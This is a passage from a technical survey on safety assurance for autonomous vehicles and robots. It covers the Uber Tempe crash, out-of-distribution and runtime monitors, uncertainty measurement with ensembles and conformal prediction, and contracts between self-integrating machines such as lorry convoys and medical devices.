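The car's radar first detected her from about 107 metres away, and the car tracked her until the impact. But whenever the software changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It instead predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. The software therefore never detected that she was walking steadily from left to right.

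At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer round the woman on the right, the way she was heading. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The car hit the woman at about 63 km/h. NTSB calculations indicate that an attentive driver who braked fully about two seconds before impact could have stopped in time.

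### Which part failed?

In Endsley's terms, perception worked at least to the extent that the car registered an object and its position. Comprehension failed, since the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. That error mattered less than the failure of projection, because anything crossing a road at walking pace will reach the next lane a few seconds later, whether it is a pedestrian or a bicycle. Projection was the decisive failure, and it happened because the software discarded the data required to predict her path.

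Sensor fusion combines the output of several sensors into one local model, and Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash as an example of it done poorly. The timeline partly supports this, but the source of the classification changed only once, from radar to lidar, and every later change was between lidar labels. The domain model was also at fault. It did not include crossing away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals, so even with the right label the software would have needed a steady track before predicting that she would cross. This omission is hard to excuse, because Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and the company's own training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

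Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to account for jaywalking. The company then simulated the crash with the September 2018 version, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version contained many changes, so the simulation can't show which would have been enough.

The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the car's model of itself gave no warning. The car was also within its operating domain. It was on a mapped route, at a permitted speed, on a dry road, and Uber had not restricted driving at night.

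### Detecting the edge of the operating domain

A machine can check some boundaries directly. Operators could start Uber's software only on a mapped route, for instance, but they had to judge the weather themselves. A lorry with nobody on board must also judge the weather. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sketches a safety argument for automated lorries driving between freight hubs, using heavy snowfall as an example. The argument needs three claims: the lorry classifies the snowfall correctly, it concludes that it has left its domain, and this triggers a manoeuvre that minimises the risk. The second claim is simple logic. The first is a perception problem again, so the rate at which lorries miss heavy snow becomes a figure to track in service.

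Engineers cannot express many of a neural network's limits as conditions to check. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside its operating domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training data may contain too few pictures of it. The network may also have failed to learn some other sign because of how its developers tuned the training. A condition check might catch the Chinese sign by detecting that the car is in China, but it would not catch the other two.

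Engineers therefore also compare new inputs with the training data, which they call out-of-distribution detection. One change they look for is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. For example, pictures taken at night are darker, but the correct label for a stop sign is the same. Hodge and colleagues list faulty sensors, unexpected weather and unrepresentative training data among the causes.

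Some detectors examine the input itself. Others, which Rueß describes, measure how far the network's neuron activations for the current input are from those recorded during training. A large distance suggests that the network has not learned to handle the input.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose dividing the operating domain into much smaller ones, each with its own simple safety check. In traffic, forward radar and emergency braking might be enough. On a motorway, it would be better to look further ahead with cameras and adjust the speed. A separate detector would need to recognise which small domain the machine is in, but they think this may be simple enough to do without AI. This is still a design idea, with less data behind it than the other approaches.

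### How well the detectors work

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared three monitors for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error in about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within a specified approach cone. The second compared four properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third, a neuron monitor, recorded the neuron values behind correct detections in training, drew boxes around clusters of them, and rejected an image if a detection's values fell outside every box.

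| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 23% | 21% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Neuron values | 20% | 11% |
| All three | 48% | 41% |

A monitor that rejected 41% of images at random would also catch about 41% of the errors. The first two monitors barely beat chance, and the neuron monitor did about twice as well as chance. Together, the three wrongly rejected 31% of all images, while the error rate among the images they let through fell only from 20% to 18%. These figures are a slightly unfair measure of the check on flight conditions, which is meant to keep the network out of situations for which nobody has evidence, even if the network happens to get them right.

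Dario and colleagues tested the check on image properties with deliberately degraded images. Under medium defocus blur, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under frosted-glass blur of the same severity, it caught about one error in six.

The results for driving are no more encouraging. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, trained a monitor to read the neuron activations of a lidar-based object detector over four successive frames and warn when the detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead. Given one frame with a miss and one without, the monitor rated the frame with the miss as more suspicious 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. At a setting that caught 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised the alarm on 76% of the frames without one. A lorry that slowed down for every alarm would make very little progress. *TRIM* presents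 the monitor as a supervisory signal that takes little computation, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

Using the detector's own confidence as a warning did worse than guessing, at 44%. This is probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains something else that the detector is very sure of.

### Familiar and still wrong

A network can misread an input even when it resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) studied them in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, using photographs of people from the same collection as the detector's training images. The person detector found only 64.3% of the people. When various unfamiliarity detectors screened out suspicious images first, it found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in the remaining images. The unfamiliarity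 detectors had little to flag, since someone half hidden behind a parked car is an ordinary sight but still easy to miss.

Zimmermann and colleagues did much better with a monitor trained on examples of the detector's own failures. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm when the two diverge. In the images this monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people, so a second model can evidently help to detect failures in familiar scenes. The monitor did not do better on every kind of unfamiliar image. In the sketches it accepted, the detector found 29.5% of the people, against 34.1% with one of the unfamiliarity detectors. Even in familiar scenes, the detector missed about 15% of the people in images the monitor had passed as safe, which is far from the bound that assurance requires.

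Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. A car may drive safely past a billboard unlike anything in its training data. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, therefore predict the paths of the machine and the obstacles around it, and check whether those paths break a safety rule. This is closer to what people want to know than whether an input is unfamiliar, but it again depends on projection, the step that failed in Tempe.

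A familiarity check would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe. The street, the lighting, the bicycle and the pedestrian were all ordinary, and only their combination was less common.

### Gaps the machine can register

Rueß misleadingly equates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, with the "known unknown", and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, with the "unknown unknown". When a parked bus blocks an autonomous lorry's view, the lorry's software can mark the area behind the bus as unseen and slow the vehicle. That uncertainty is epistemic, but it is a known unknown. For safety, the type of uncertainty matters less than whether the machine's model contains any entry for what is missing.

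The Uber car had both kinds of gap. When the software labelled the woman a vehicle, it had no record that anything was wrong. When it labelled her an unknown object, it had in effect recorded that it could not identify her, but the design made no use of that record and treated unknown objects as stationary. So a recognised gap is useful only if it makes the machine more cautious.

A failed prediction can alert a machine to a gap in its knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a form of perception in which the machine uses its local model to predict what the sensors will report next, then corrects the model when the prediction is wrong. A large error, which they call a surprise, triggers slower and more thorough reasoning. Suppose a vehicle that a car has been tracking some distance ahead suddenly disappears. The slower process might infer that something undetected, such as a white lorry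 against bright clouds, is now in the way, add it to the local model and have the car change lanes.

In Tempe, such a mechanism would have had repeated errors to detect, because the woman kept appearing further to the right than the software had predicted. But it would have needed the history that Uber's software discarded. It also can't detect an error that the prediction and the sensor reading share, and Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for it. Engineers would have to decide how large an error counts as a surprise. That depends on how uncertain the prediction was, so the machine needs a numerical estimate of its own uncertainty.

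## How uncertainty is measured and how it accumulates

A lorry's software may estimate that the vehicle ahead is 60 metres away. To choose a safe speed, the software also needs a figure for how wrong that estimate could be. The lorry's makers need to know where the error comes from, because more data would shrink only some errors.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Further information can reduce epistemic uncertainty (lack of knowledge), but more information of the same kind cannot reduce aleatoric uncertainty (chance variation). If a radar's readings of a parked car scatter by ten centimetres, that scatter is aleatoric, because taking a thousand readings won't make the next one less variable. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar lorry's brakes is epistemic, because a brake test would largely resolve it.

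Let x be what the machine observes, y what it has to predict, and θ the unknown parameters of its model. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in y that would remain if x and θ were both known, and epistemic uncertainty is the extra spread that comes from not knowing θ. The division between them therefore depends on what x contains and which model the engineers chose.

Whether uncertainty about another driver's intention is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what a vehicle can observe. Suppose a van may be about to change lanes. A lorry with only a radar will meet vans that have identical positions and speeds but go on to do different things, and no amount of radar data will tell them apart, so for that lorry the uncertainty is aleatoric. With a camera that can see the van's indicator, some of it becomes epistemic, and a radio message from the van could remove most of the rest. If the driver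 hasn't decided yet, no sensor or message can reveal the intention. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) represents pedestrians' intentions as random noise. This makes calculation easier, but it describes what the car can observe, not how pedestrians decide. An engineer who took it literally would widen the safety margin and not consider adding a sensor.

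Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on the time available. *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System* (Esterle, Porter and Woodcock, 2021) discusses robots that assemble themselves into structures, and classes sudden, never-experienced situations under aleatoric uncertainty because the robots cannot learn them. By the definition above this looks wrong, since a robot that had met the situation before would be less uncertain. The classification makes sense only if "irreducible" means irreducible in the half-second available.

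The lorry that slowed down for the hidden area behind a bus had recognised a gap in its knowledge, contrary to Rueß's equation of epistemic uncertainty with the "unknown unknown". In fact, uncertainty of either kind can be recognised or unrecognised:

| | Recognised | Unrecognised |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Scatter in radar readings, which the software allows for | Random radar dropouts that no test revealed |
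| Epistemic | Brake wear on an unfamiliar lorry, for which the follower leaves a longer gap | A load that sticks out behind the lorry ahead, which its broadcast length omits |

Rueß himself proposes to measure epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among several networks, which would be impossible if such uncertainty were unrecognised by definition. The methods that follow quantify the uncertainties in the left-hand column. An unrecognised uncertainty may affect the resulting numbers, but is not guaranteed to.

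### Ensembles and Bayesian networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that do the same task. To use one for estimating distance:

1. Engineers train several networks, starting each from different random parameters and sometimes giving each a different sample of the data.
2. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the distance.
3. The machine averages the means to get its estimate.
4. It adds up two variances to get the total:

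total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of the networks' means

The first term estimates the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. Suppose four networks put a car at 58, 60, 60 and 62 metres, each with a variance of 1 square metre. The variance of the means is 2, so the total is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.7 metres. For an overturned trailer, the same networks might give 40, 55, 65 and 80 metres, with the same variance of 1 each. The average is still 60, but the standard deviation is now almost 15 metres, where a single network would have given 1 metre. The larger figure is a good reason for the lorry to slow down.

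However, networks that learned from the same data tend to have the same gaps. If no training image contained an overturned trailer, the four networks might disagree widely, or they might all output an open road, in which case the epistemic term is close to zero when it should be large.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each fixed parameter. Engineers first choose a prior distribution, p(θ). Bayes' rule then combines it with the training data D:

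p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) × p(θ)

The result, the posterior, gives more weight to parameters that make the data likely. To predict, the machine averages over all possible parameters in proportion to that weight:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can calculate this integral exactly for a network with millions of parameters. In practice, the software draws several sets of parameters from an approximation to the posterior, runs the network with each set, and splits the variance as for an ensemble. Rueß therefore treats Bayesian networks as a type of ensemble. Their advantage is that the weights follow from an explicit assumption rather than from accidents of training. But few engineers could justify a particular prior for each parameter of such a network, and the posterior covers only the models that the engineers allowed for. If all of those models are wrong, the posterior can still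 concentrate on the best of them, given enough data.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction starts from errors that a model has actually made, so it works even for a model whose inner workings nobody understands. For a car that predicts where pedestrians will walk, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the standard procedure:

1. Choose a score for the error, such as the greatest distance between the predicted and the actual position over the next few seconds.
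2. Collect N recorded paths that the model did not train on, and calculate the score for each.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Draw a tube of radius q around each new prediction, and keep the car out of it.

The guarantee is that

P(new score ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

With 199 recorded paths and a failure rate of 5%, q is the 190th smallest score. If the new path comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is no larger than q is therefore at least 190 in 200, or 95%.

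The argument assumes only that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them, including the new one, does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a fixed distribution always satisfy this. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, though the tube may then be too wide to drive around.

*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds on average, not for a specific case. If fog makes up 5% of driving, coverage could be 94% in clear weather and only 14% in fog, and still be 90% overall. The average also covers all the calibration sets the engineers might have collected, so coverage may be lower with the set they have. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter guarantee, which holds for that set with a chosen confidence but requires a somewhat larger margin.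 With the formula that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, engineers with 1,000 recorded paths need to calibrate to about 94% to be 95% confident of 90% coverage.

Very low failure rates are impractical because they require too many recorded paths. When the position in step 3 exceeds N, the only valid radius is infinite, so a finite tube with failure rate α requires at least 1/α − 1 recorded paths. A failure rate of one in a thousand requires 999 paths, and aviation's one in a billion would require almost a billion.

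### How a machine spoils its own evidence

Suppose engineers record how pedestrians cross in front of a cautious car, find that the prediction errors are small, and shrink the tube. The car now passes closer and faster, and people who used to walk straight across begin to hesitate or jump back. The new paths no longer resemble the recorded ones, so exchangeability fails. New recordings would give a new q, which would change the driving again. Binny and Dixit call this an endogenous distribution shift, a change in the data that the machine's own controller causes.

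This can also happen in an unoccupied room, because a robot that allows for errors in its obstacle detector takes a different route and sees the furniture from angles that were rare in the calibration data. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) notes that successive measurements from a working robot are correlated, and that worn hardware and drifting sensors also shift the data. Some changes are harmless. According to *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the loss of coverage depends only on how far the distribution of states in which the robot errs has moved. Starting farther from the obstacles, for example, may barely change that distribution.

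Other learning machines are a more serious problem. Binny and Dixit recalibrate repeatedly and prove that the process settles down if small changes in the data lead to still smaller changes in the next round. But the other agents in their model react to the car using fixed planning rules and don't learn. If every lorry in a convoy recalibrates or retrains, the rules change between rounds, and the proof no longer applies.

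### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

One repair is to reweight the old data to resemble the new, which requires knowing how much more or less likely each observation has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these likelihood ratios are hard to evaluate when the observations have many dimensions, as camera images do.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the tube instead. After each round of driving they set

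next radius = q + β × (change in the car's plan)

where β is a bound on how strongly pedestrians react to such a change. They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 runs per round, a 90% target and a predictor that deliberately ignored pedestrians' reactions. The share of pedestrians who stayed inside the tube remained at the target, even as the tube shrank from a cautious initial size. When the simulated car recalibrated without the extra term, the share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. In a second simulation, with quadcopters, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 metre and coverage stayed above 90%. That was an easier test, because the other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and none occurred under any method. On a real street nobody knows β. Engineers can estimate it from data, but then the guarantee is only as good as the estimate.

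*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots. It counts a whole mission as one data point and, in the strictest version, scores it by the worst robot of each type. The robots' errors can then depend on one another in any way, as long as the missions are independent. In a simulation, three light and three heavy drones carried a load together. The target was for errors to stay within the margin in 90% of missions. They did so in 99.9% of missions for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones, so the margins were wider than necessary. The method used 500 missions in each of five rounds, and a convoy that forms on the motorway for one trip has no such history to draw on.

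A third approach adjusts the margin continually, widening it after errors and narrowing it after successes. It does not require exchangeability, but it controls only the long-run average, so a robot could fail repeatedly in a crowd and still meet its target by succeeding in empty corridors. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) use this approach in *CoCoNav* and are unusually open about what their version leaves out. Their bound on how often the robot comes too close to someone is the sum of the chosen failure rate, a term that shrinks with time, the rate at which the tracker loses a pedestrian, and the rate at which the robot finds no action that passes its safety check. In a simulated crowd of twelve people crossing its path, the robot reached its goal in eight of ten runs and collided in one. Two of the rival methods each reached the goal once. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged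 robot but report no figures for it.

The other results are modest. *CoSMO* (2026), a mapping system also shown on a four-legged robot, used online calibration to reduce a measure of collisions from 13.1% to 9.8%. In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026), a neural network set the safety margin, and the robot fell just short of its 99% target.

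### Calibrated but unsafe

A component is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence are correct:

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Engineers check calibration by sorting predictions into groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error.

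A component can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If people appear in 2% of images, software that outputs "2%" for every image is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish images with people from images without them. Even a component that is both calibrated and informative can be dangerous, because a planner uses its outputs selectively. The planner steers towards apparent gaps, some of which will be obstacles that the detector missed.

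In a hardware experiment, *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of the same detector on a four-legged robot crossing a room full of chairs, in 30 different layouts. Both versions enlarged the detected boxes by a conformal margin with an 85% target. In the first, the target applied to an average over rooms and viewpoints, which gave a margin of 2 centimetres, and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. In the second, the target applied to the worst viewpoint in each room, which gave a margin of 73 centimetres, and the robot stayed safe in 90% of the trials. The worst view is the relevant one because a single bad view is enough to send a robot into a chair.

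Thirty trials are too few to confirm the 85% figure, since a robot that was safe only 80% of the time would do this well in about one of every eight sets of thirty trials. The trials also used stationary chairs, so they don't show how safe the robot would be in moving traffic.

### From parts to the whole

Rueß argues that engineers should worry less about the uncertainty of single components than about that of the whole system. Forward propagation means calculating the second from the first. A lorry's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. At 80 km/h and 5 metres per second squared, that is about 49 metres. If the errors in v and a are small and independent, then

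variance of distance ≈ (v/a)² × variance of v + (v²/2a²)² × variance of a

If the standard deviation is 0.2 metres per second for the speed and 0.5 metres per second squared for the deceleration, the speed alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.9 metres and the brakes 4.9 metres. Together they give 5.0 metres, so even a perfect speedometer would only reduce the total to 4.9 metres. For systems too complicated for a formula, engineers run a simulation thousands of times, drawing random values for every input each time, and look at the spread of the results.

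The inverse problem is to infer causes from observed results. Suppose the lorry takes 55 metres to stop. Its deceleration must have been about 4.5 m/s², but either worn brakes or a wet road would explain that equally well. Rueß suggests a Bayesian approach, in which engineers give each cause a prior probability and update it with the evidence. Evidence that the road was dry, for example, would make worn brakes much more likely. Without any information about the road, the data can't separate the two causes, however precisely the lorry measures the distance.

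The formula for the braking distance assumed independent errors, and that assumption can be disastrously wrong. Suppose that a detector misses an obstacle in 1% of frames, and that a lorry fails to brake only if three successive frames miss it. If the misses are independent, the probability is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that persists, such as low sun or a pedestrian's dark clothing. A miss of that kind has a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the next two frames will then miss the obstacle as well. The probability of three misses is now about one in a thousand.

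Both detectors miss 1% of frames, so a test that scores frames one at a time would give them the same score. Waiting for ten frames instead of three would hardly help, and neither would adding a second camera that faces the same sun. Even if engineers eliminated all the other misses, which make up nine-tenths of the total, the lorry would be almost exactly as dangerous as before. The danger is greater in a convoy, because lorries on the same road share the weather and the light, and quite possibly a camera supplier.

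### Failure rates by situation

One way to expose a persistent cause is to count failures separately for each situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operating domain by conditions such as weather and light. For each combination, the software counts a component's successes, r, and failures, s, and estimates its probability of success as

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra numbers represent a prior guess of 50% with the weight of two observations. A second figure, 2 / (r + s + 2), measures the estimate's uncertainty. It starts at 1 and falls as observations come in. When the machine is unsure of its situation, the software splits the observation between the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the probability of rain is 80%, a miss adds 0.8 to the failures in rain and 0.2 to those in dry weather. For an overall figure, the software weights each situation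 by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a standard object detector and a public collection of driving images. For people, the results included:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
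| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The weighted overall estimate is 65.3%, the same as in the first row, but its uncertainty is 21 times as large because it includes the doubt about rare situations. The first row alone would make the detector's performance seem better established than it is. Herd and colleagues suggest that a maker could respond to the last row by collecting more data or by keeping the machine out of fog at those hours. Keeping it out of the fog seems wise, since even 22 observations make it very unlikely that the detector does as well there as on a clear day. This assumes the observations are roughly independent, but several of the people may have been in the same image.

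The dependence problem therefore also arises within each situation. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in conditions that the categories do not separate, and they too mention dark clothing at night. Finer categories would help, but the number of situations grows quickly. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 situations, most of them with hardly any data. Misidentifying the situation also affects the estimates. When Herd and colleagues moved a few clear-day results into the fog category, the estimate for fog rose visibly. The software gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so a detector that has deteriorated keeps its good record for a long time. The test also used images in which people had already marked every pedestrian, whereas for a lorry in service there would have to be some other way to identify the pedestrians its detector had missed.

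Rare failures are still as hard to estimate as with conformal prediction. After n successes and no failures, the estimated failure rate is 1/(n + 2), so a thousand trials without a failure give an estimate of about one in a thousand.

### Rueß's six tasks

Rueß divides the work on uncertainty into six tasks, and in 2022 he found no comprehensive set of methods for them. Progress since then has been uneven:

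| Task | What it requires | Methods now |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Safe limits for the machine, and the requirements on learned components and data that follow from them | Usable for distances and speeds |
| Prediction | Finding all sources of uncertainty, measuring them and calculating their joint effect | Usable for sources that engineers have identified |
| Assurance | Measures and arguments good enough to support a safety claim | Partial |
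| Design | Building systems from parts, together with their safety cases | Largely missing |
| Analysis | Measuring and reducing uncertainty about what learned components do | Usable where failures are fairly common |
| Maintenance | Keeping the figures valid while the machine learns | Mostly simulations |

Analysis is the most developed. An engineer can already apply conformal prediction to an existing detector, or count its failures by situation, and get a valid failure rate if the assumptions hold. That rate will be a few per cent, or perhaps one in a thousand with a lot of data. Prediction works only for the sources of uncertainty that engineers have listed, and no method can show that the list is complete. Assurance also needs confidence in the argument that connects such figures to a safety claim, which is different from confidence in a prediction.

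For maintenance, the repairs of 2025 and 2026 make progress on a problem that Rueß identified but could not solve. They apply to a machine, or a team under one calibration scheme, that changes its behaviour in small, measured steps. Their assumptions do not cover a federation in which every member learns on its own schedule.

Design has advanced least. Herd and colleagues plan to feed the estimates for one component into those for the next, but so far they have evaluated only single components. To combine its figures with those of the lorry ahead, a following lorry would need the other maker's failure rates for the current weather and light, and would need to know which causes of failure the two lorries share. The ENSEMBLE joining check uses only the other lorry's position and length.

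## How machines integrate themselves into a joint system

In self-integration, machines form a joint system by finding, adapting to and checking one another, without an engineer. For example, if the makers of two lorries had never been in contact, unlike those in ENSEMBLE, the lorries would have to establish on the road what each could rely on the other to do.

### From components to self-integrating systems

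A patient in intensive care may be connected to a dozen or more devices, each of which operates in ignorance of the others. Doctors and nurses combine them into a coherent treatment. Rushby (2016), in *Trustworthy Self-Integrating Systems*, considers what it would take for the devices to do this themselves. He distinguishes several ways of building a larger whole:

- A component is a part that its maker designed for a larger whole, such as a brake valve.
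- A system of systems combines machines that each have a purpose of their own. Nobody designed them as parts, so they often cooperate awkwardly.
- An open adaptive system is self-sufficient too, but its maker intended it to cooperate, and it adjusts its behaviour to work better with its neighbours.
- A self-integrating system delivers something new. An app written for the purpose, or one of the machines, looks for useful capabilities nearby, has the other machines reconfigure themselves and generates any software that is missing between them.

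Rushby gives a harmless example from his home, where his phone shows photographs from a computer in another room on the television. He set this up very easily, but it doesn't work very well. The computer sends every photograph at full resolution over a slow connection, and the phone requests the next one too early, so everything hangs. He expects people to start using arrangements like this for critical purposes, such as showing images during a medical procedure, because they usually work well enough.

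### Safe devices, unsafe combination

Rushby uses a surgical laser and an anaesthesia machine to show that safety does not compose, meaning that a combination of safe systems is not necessarily safe. Patients under general anaesthesia usually receive extra oxygen, but the anaesthetist leaves it out during throat operations that use a laser, because in abundant oxygen the laser can burn the patient or start a fire. The laser is safe in ordinary air and the anaesthesia machine is safe in a room without a laser, so each can have a sound safety case even though the two can be dangerous together.

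Safety evidence always concerns a machine in some environment. When two machines join, each becomes part of the other's environment, and the old evidence may not cover the new conditions. For example, a fire could start if one machine supplies heat and the other supplies plenty of oxygen. An analyst who examines either machine alone can easily miss this hazard.

Somebody who notices the danger can have the laser send the anaesthesia machine a request for less oxygen. The request must go to the machine that serves the same patient, and a faulty device elsewhere must not be able to send one. The laser should fire only once the oxygen level has fallen, because the anaesthesia machine might fail to act on the request. If the patient suddenly needs more oxygen to survive, that need must override the laser. These requirements all concern the combination of the two machines, so neither machine's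 existing safety case contains them.

### When the link fails

Rushby's painkiller pump shows how much can depend on one detail of the joint design. The pump gives a dose when the patient presses a button, within limits that a built-in model sets to prevent an overdose. The limits are conservative, so some patients stay in pain unnecessarily. A pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, gives a more specific warning of an overdose. An app that connects the two could therefore relieve more pain at less risk, either by blocking doses or by approving them:

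| Design | While the link works | When the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking: the pump obeys the button unless the app forbids it | The app stops doses when an overdose approaches | No stop message arrives, and the pump keeps dosing |
| Approving: the pump obeys the button only if the app permits it | The app withholds permission when an overdose approaches | No permission arrives, so the patient may be in pain but cannot overdose |

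The two designs behave the same while the link works, so tests with a working link would not reveal the difference. In either design, a fault in the app must not be able to imitate a button press.

A convoy involves the same choice. A follower that keeps a short gap until a warning arrives has a blocking design, and a radio failure would silently remove its protection. A better design keeps the short gap only while fresh messages continue to arrive.

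Approval works for the pump because withholding a dose is safe, but it is not safe to stop a heart-lung machine. Surgeons may switch one off briefly to keep the patient's chest still for an X-ray, and then have to remember to switch it on again. If the camera could stop the machine and the link then failed, the machine might not restart. Rushby prefers to have the heart-lung machine signal the still moments in its cycle and the camera take the picture during one of them, so that the camera never has to control the machine.

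### Four levels of integration

Mario Trapp and Daniel Schneider, of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, distinguished four levels of assurance for machines that combine in the field. They named each level after the part of the safety work that moves to runtime. Rushby, in *Automated Integration Of Potentially Hazardous Open Systems*, a later talk, restated the levels roughly as follows:

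| Level | What has to happen when machines meet | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety certificates | Nothing, because each machine is safe whatever the others do | In use |
| 2. Safety cases | Each machine is safe under stated assumptions, and software checks that the others satisfy them | Work on tractors and their implements; trials with rescue drones |
| 3. Verification | The assumptions do not match, so software adds a wrapper or monitor that excludes the troublesome cases | Prototypes that generate message translators |
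| 4. Hazard analysis | Software searches for hazards that only the combination has | A sketch |

In the talk, Rushby judged that level 1 had arrived, level 2 was achievable, level 3 was feasible and level 4 was at least conceivable. The later drone trials support his view of level 2. The laser and the anaesthesia machine need level 4 until somebody has identified the danger of fire. After that, level 3 is enough, because a simple interlock can keep the laser off while the oxygen is high.

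### Shared vocabularies and translators

Machines can check each other's assumptions only if they use terms with the same meanings. For example, a blood pressure sensor in a drip line needs a correction for the difference in height between the sensor and the patient, and some hospital beds can report their height. Software that combines the two must distinguish corrected readings from uncorrected ones, or it may apply the correction twice or not at all.

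Engineers deal with this by writing an ontology, a formal vocabulary that defines each term and its relations to others. NATO developed a framework of this kind, SILF, for messages between command and control systems. A central hub, or a wrapper at either end, translates each message. ONISTT, a prototype from the research institute SRI, generates such translators automatically. It was built mainly for military training exercises that mix live and simulated forces, and it can reconcile different units, levels of accuracy and ways of recording time. It can also detect when two systems are too different for the intended purpose.

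A translator cannot supply information that the sender left out. If one lorry's broadcast length includes an overhanging load and another's does not, the vocabulary needs separate terms for the two lengths, and each maker has to use the right one. Esterle and colleagues suggest that machines could also work out meanings through play and controlled experiments, which would reduce the need for a common vocabulary. They add that the machines must not endanger anyone while experimenting and would need rules agreed in advance. Lorries travelling at 90 km/h would therefore have little opportunity to experiment.

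### The convoy as a contract

With a shared vocabulary, a maker can publish a contract, which states what its machine guarantees to others provided that its own assumptions hold. Write A₁ and G₁ for the assumptions and guarantees of one machine, and A₂ and G₂ for those of another. The two fit together if

G₁ implies A₂, and G₂ implies A₁

apart from assumptions about the surroundings, which need separate evidence. If each guarantee depends on the other, the reasoning can become circular, and engineers must also show that both hold at the start and that neither can fail first. The simplest convoy avoids this problem, because the follower relies on the leader but the leader does not rely on the follower.

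Suppose that both lorries are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The leader's contract guarantees that it never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared. The follower can always brake at 5 or more, and its brakes respond after a known delay. If the leader makes an emergency stop, the follower avoids hitting it as long as

gap ≥ v × delay + v²/(2 × 5) − v²/(2 × 6)

The first term is the distance the follower covers before it starts to brake. The other two are the stopping distances of the follower, 62.5 metres, and the leader, 52.1 metres. These differ by 10.4 metres, and each second of delay before the follower brakes adds 25 metres to the total.

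Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, use a fuller version of this formula, which allows for a follower that is still accelerating during the delay. They also explain what a follower must do without a guarantee, which is to assume the worst that physics allows. For the leader's braking, they suggest 9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration of gravity. Taking a delay of 0.3 seconds with radio and 1 second without, the gaps are:

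| What the follower can rely on | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The leader's guarantee and a radio link | 18 m |
| The leader's guarantee only | 35 m |
| Neither | 56 m |

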